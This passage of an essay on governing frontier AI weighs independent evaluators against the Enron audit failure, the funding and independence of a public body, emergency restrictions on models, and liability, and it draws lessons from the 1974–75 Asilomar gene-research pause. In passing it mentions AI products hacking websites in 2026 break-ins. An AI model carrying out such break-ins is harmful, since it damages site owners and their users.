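Karpf is right about the danger, but Enron is an awkward example because the law did require it to have an auditor. The audit failed partly because Enron chose the auditor and paid it large fees for auditing and consulting. Requiring AI companies to use evaluators would not be enough if each company could still choose its own. After Enron, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors, barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and made senior audit staff wait a year before taking certain top jobs at a client.

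AI law could copy these rules. Developers could also pay a fee to a public body that chose the evaluators and set their salaries. The FDA gets much of its budget for reviewing drugs from manufacturers' fees. Critics worry that this gives manufacturers influence over the agency, but a manufacturer can't pick a more lenient reviewer.

A government body also needs to be independent of politicians' quarrels. The Center for American Progress points out that the Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February 2026. When the same administration restricts Anthropic's models, the decision can look like revenge even if it is sound.

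### Who can take the power back

Voters can't remove Anthropic's founders, and the embedded evaluators don't give them a way to do so. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. The company can therefore dismiss its evaluator, which the public can't do. An evaluator that resigned in protest could still do some damage to the company's reputation, but only if the press and customers noticed.

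The federal arrangement is easier to reverse in principle, since voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law. In practice, a president serves for four years, and judges have little power to review export controls. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants any restriction to come with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts, and possibly a way for Congress to overrule it. An emergency order that expired after 30 days unless Congress renewed it would let a president act quickly without letting one person decide indefinitely.

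In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) favors putting pressure on the companies directly. He thinks they would slow themselves down if they were liable when their products hacked websites and the government strictly enforced the rules. One advantage is that officials would not have to approve every model. Liability suits break-ins like those of 2026, where the victims can still sue, but fines imposed after a catastrophe would come too late. To prevent a catastrophe, somebody needs the power to stop a model beforehand.

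### Asilomar

The best-known case of experts restraining themselves comes from biology. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to move genes from one organism to another, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, including those that put genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. The group could not enforce this, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

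In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar and agreed to end the general pause. They matched precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the scientists agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. The next year, the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the researchers it funded, and later relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated.

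The pause lasted about seven months and did little lasting damage to the field. By 1982, Americans could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria. Nobody has traced an epidemic to this research, but that may be because the original danger was small, in which case the precautions prevented little. The scientists could not have known in 1974 whether the danger was small, and a short delay gave them time to find out.

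The organisers did so by concentrating on laboratory safety and leaving out biological weapons, the alteration of human genes, and who would own and profit from the technology. Stanford University had already applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause, and its inventors were two signatories of Berg's letter. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was secretly building a large biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. A meeting of biologists could hardly have stopped that programme, but agreement on laboratory safety did nothing to reduce the danger from people who wanted to cause harm.

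Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and then to lift it. His objection to lifting it is stronger, because resuming risky experiments exposes other people to the danger again. Scientists need nobody's permission to stop their own experiments, and a short pause is easy to reverse. Asilomar met two of the conditions for delegation, a clear goal and reasonable disclosure, since journalists attended. But it had no public mandate, and it was not independent, because the people setting the rules would have to follow them.

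The public did get a say in one place, Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier gene experiments in the city, including those planned at Harvard, and appointed a panel of residents, most of them not scientists, to study the experiments. After months of hearing from both sides, the panel recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council agreed.

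AI companies could copy the Berg letter more easily than the enforceable rules that followed it. Most of the biologists depended on public grants, so a government agency could turn their agreement into rules by threatening to withdraw the money. Frontier developers get their money from investors and customers, who have no duty to protect anyone else, so Congress would have to pass a law to create similar leverage.
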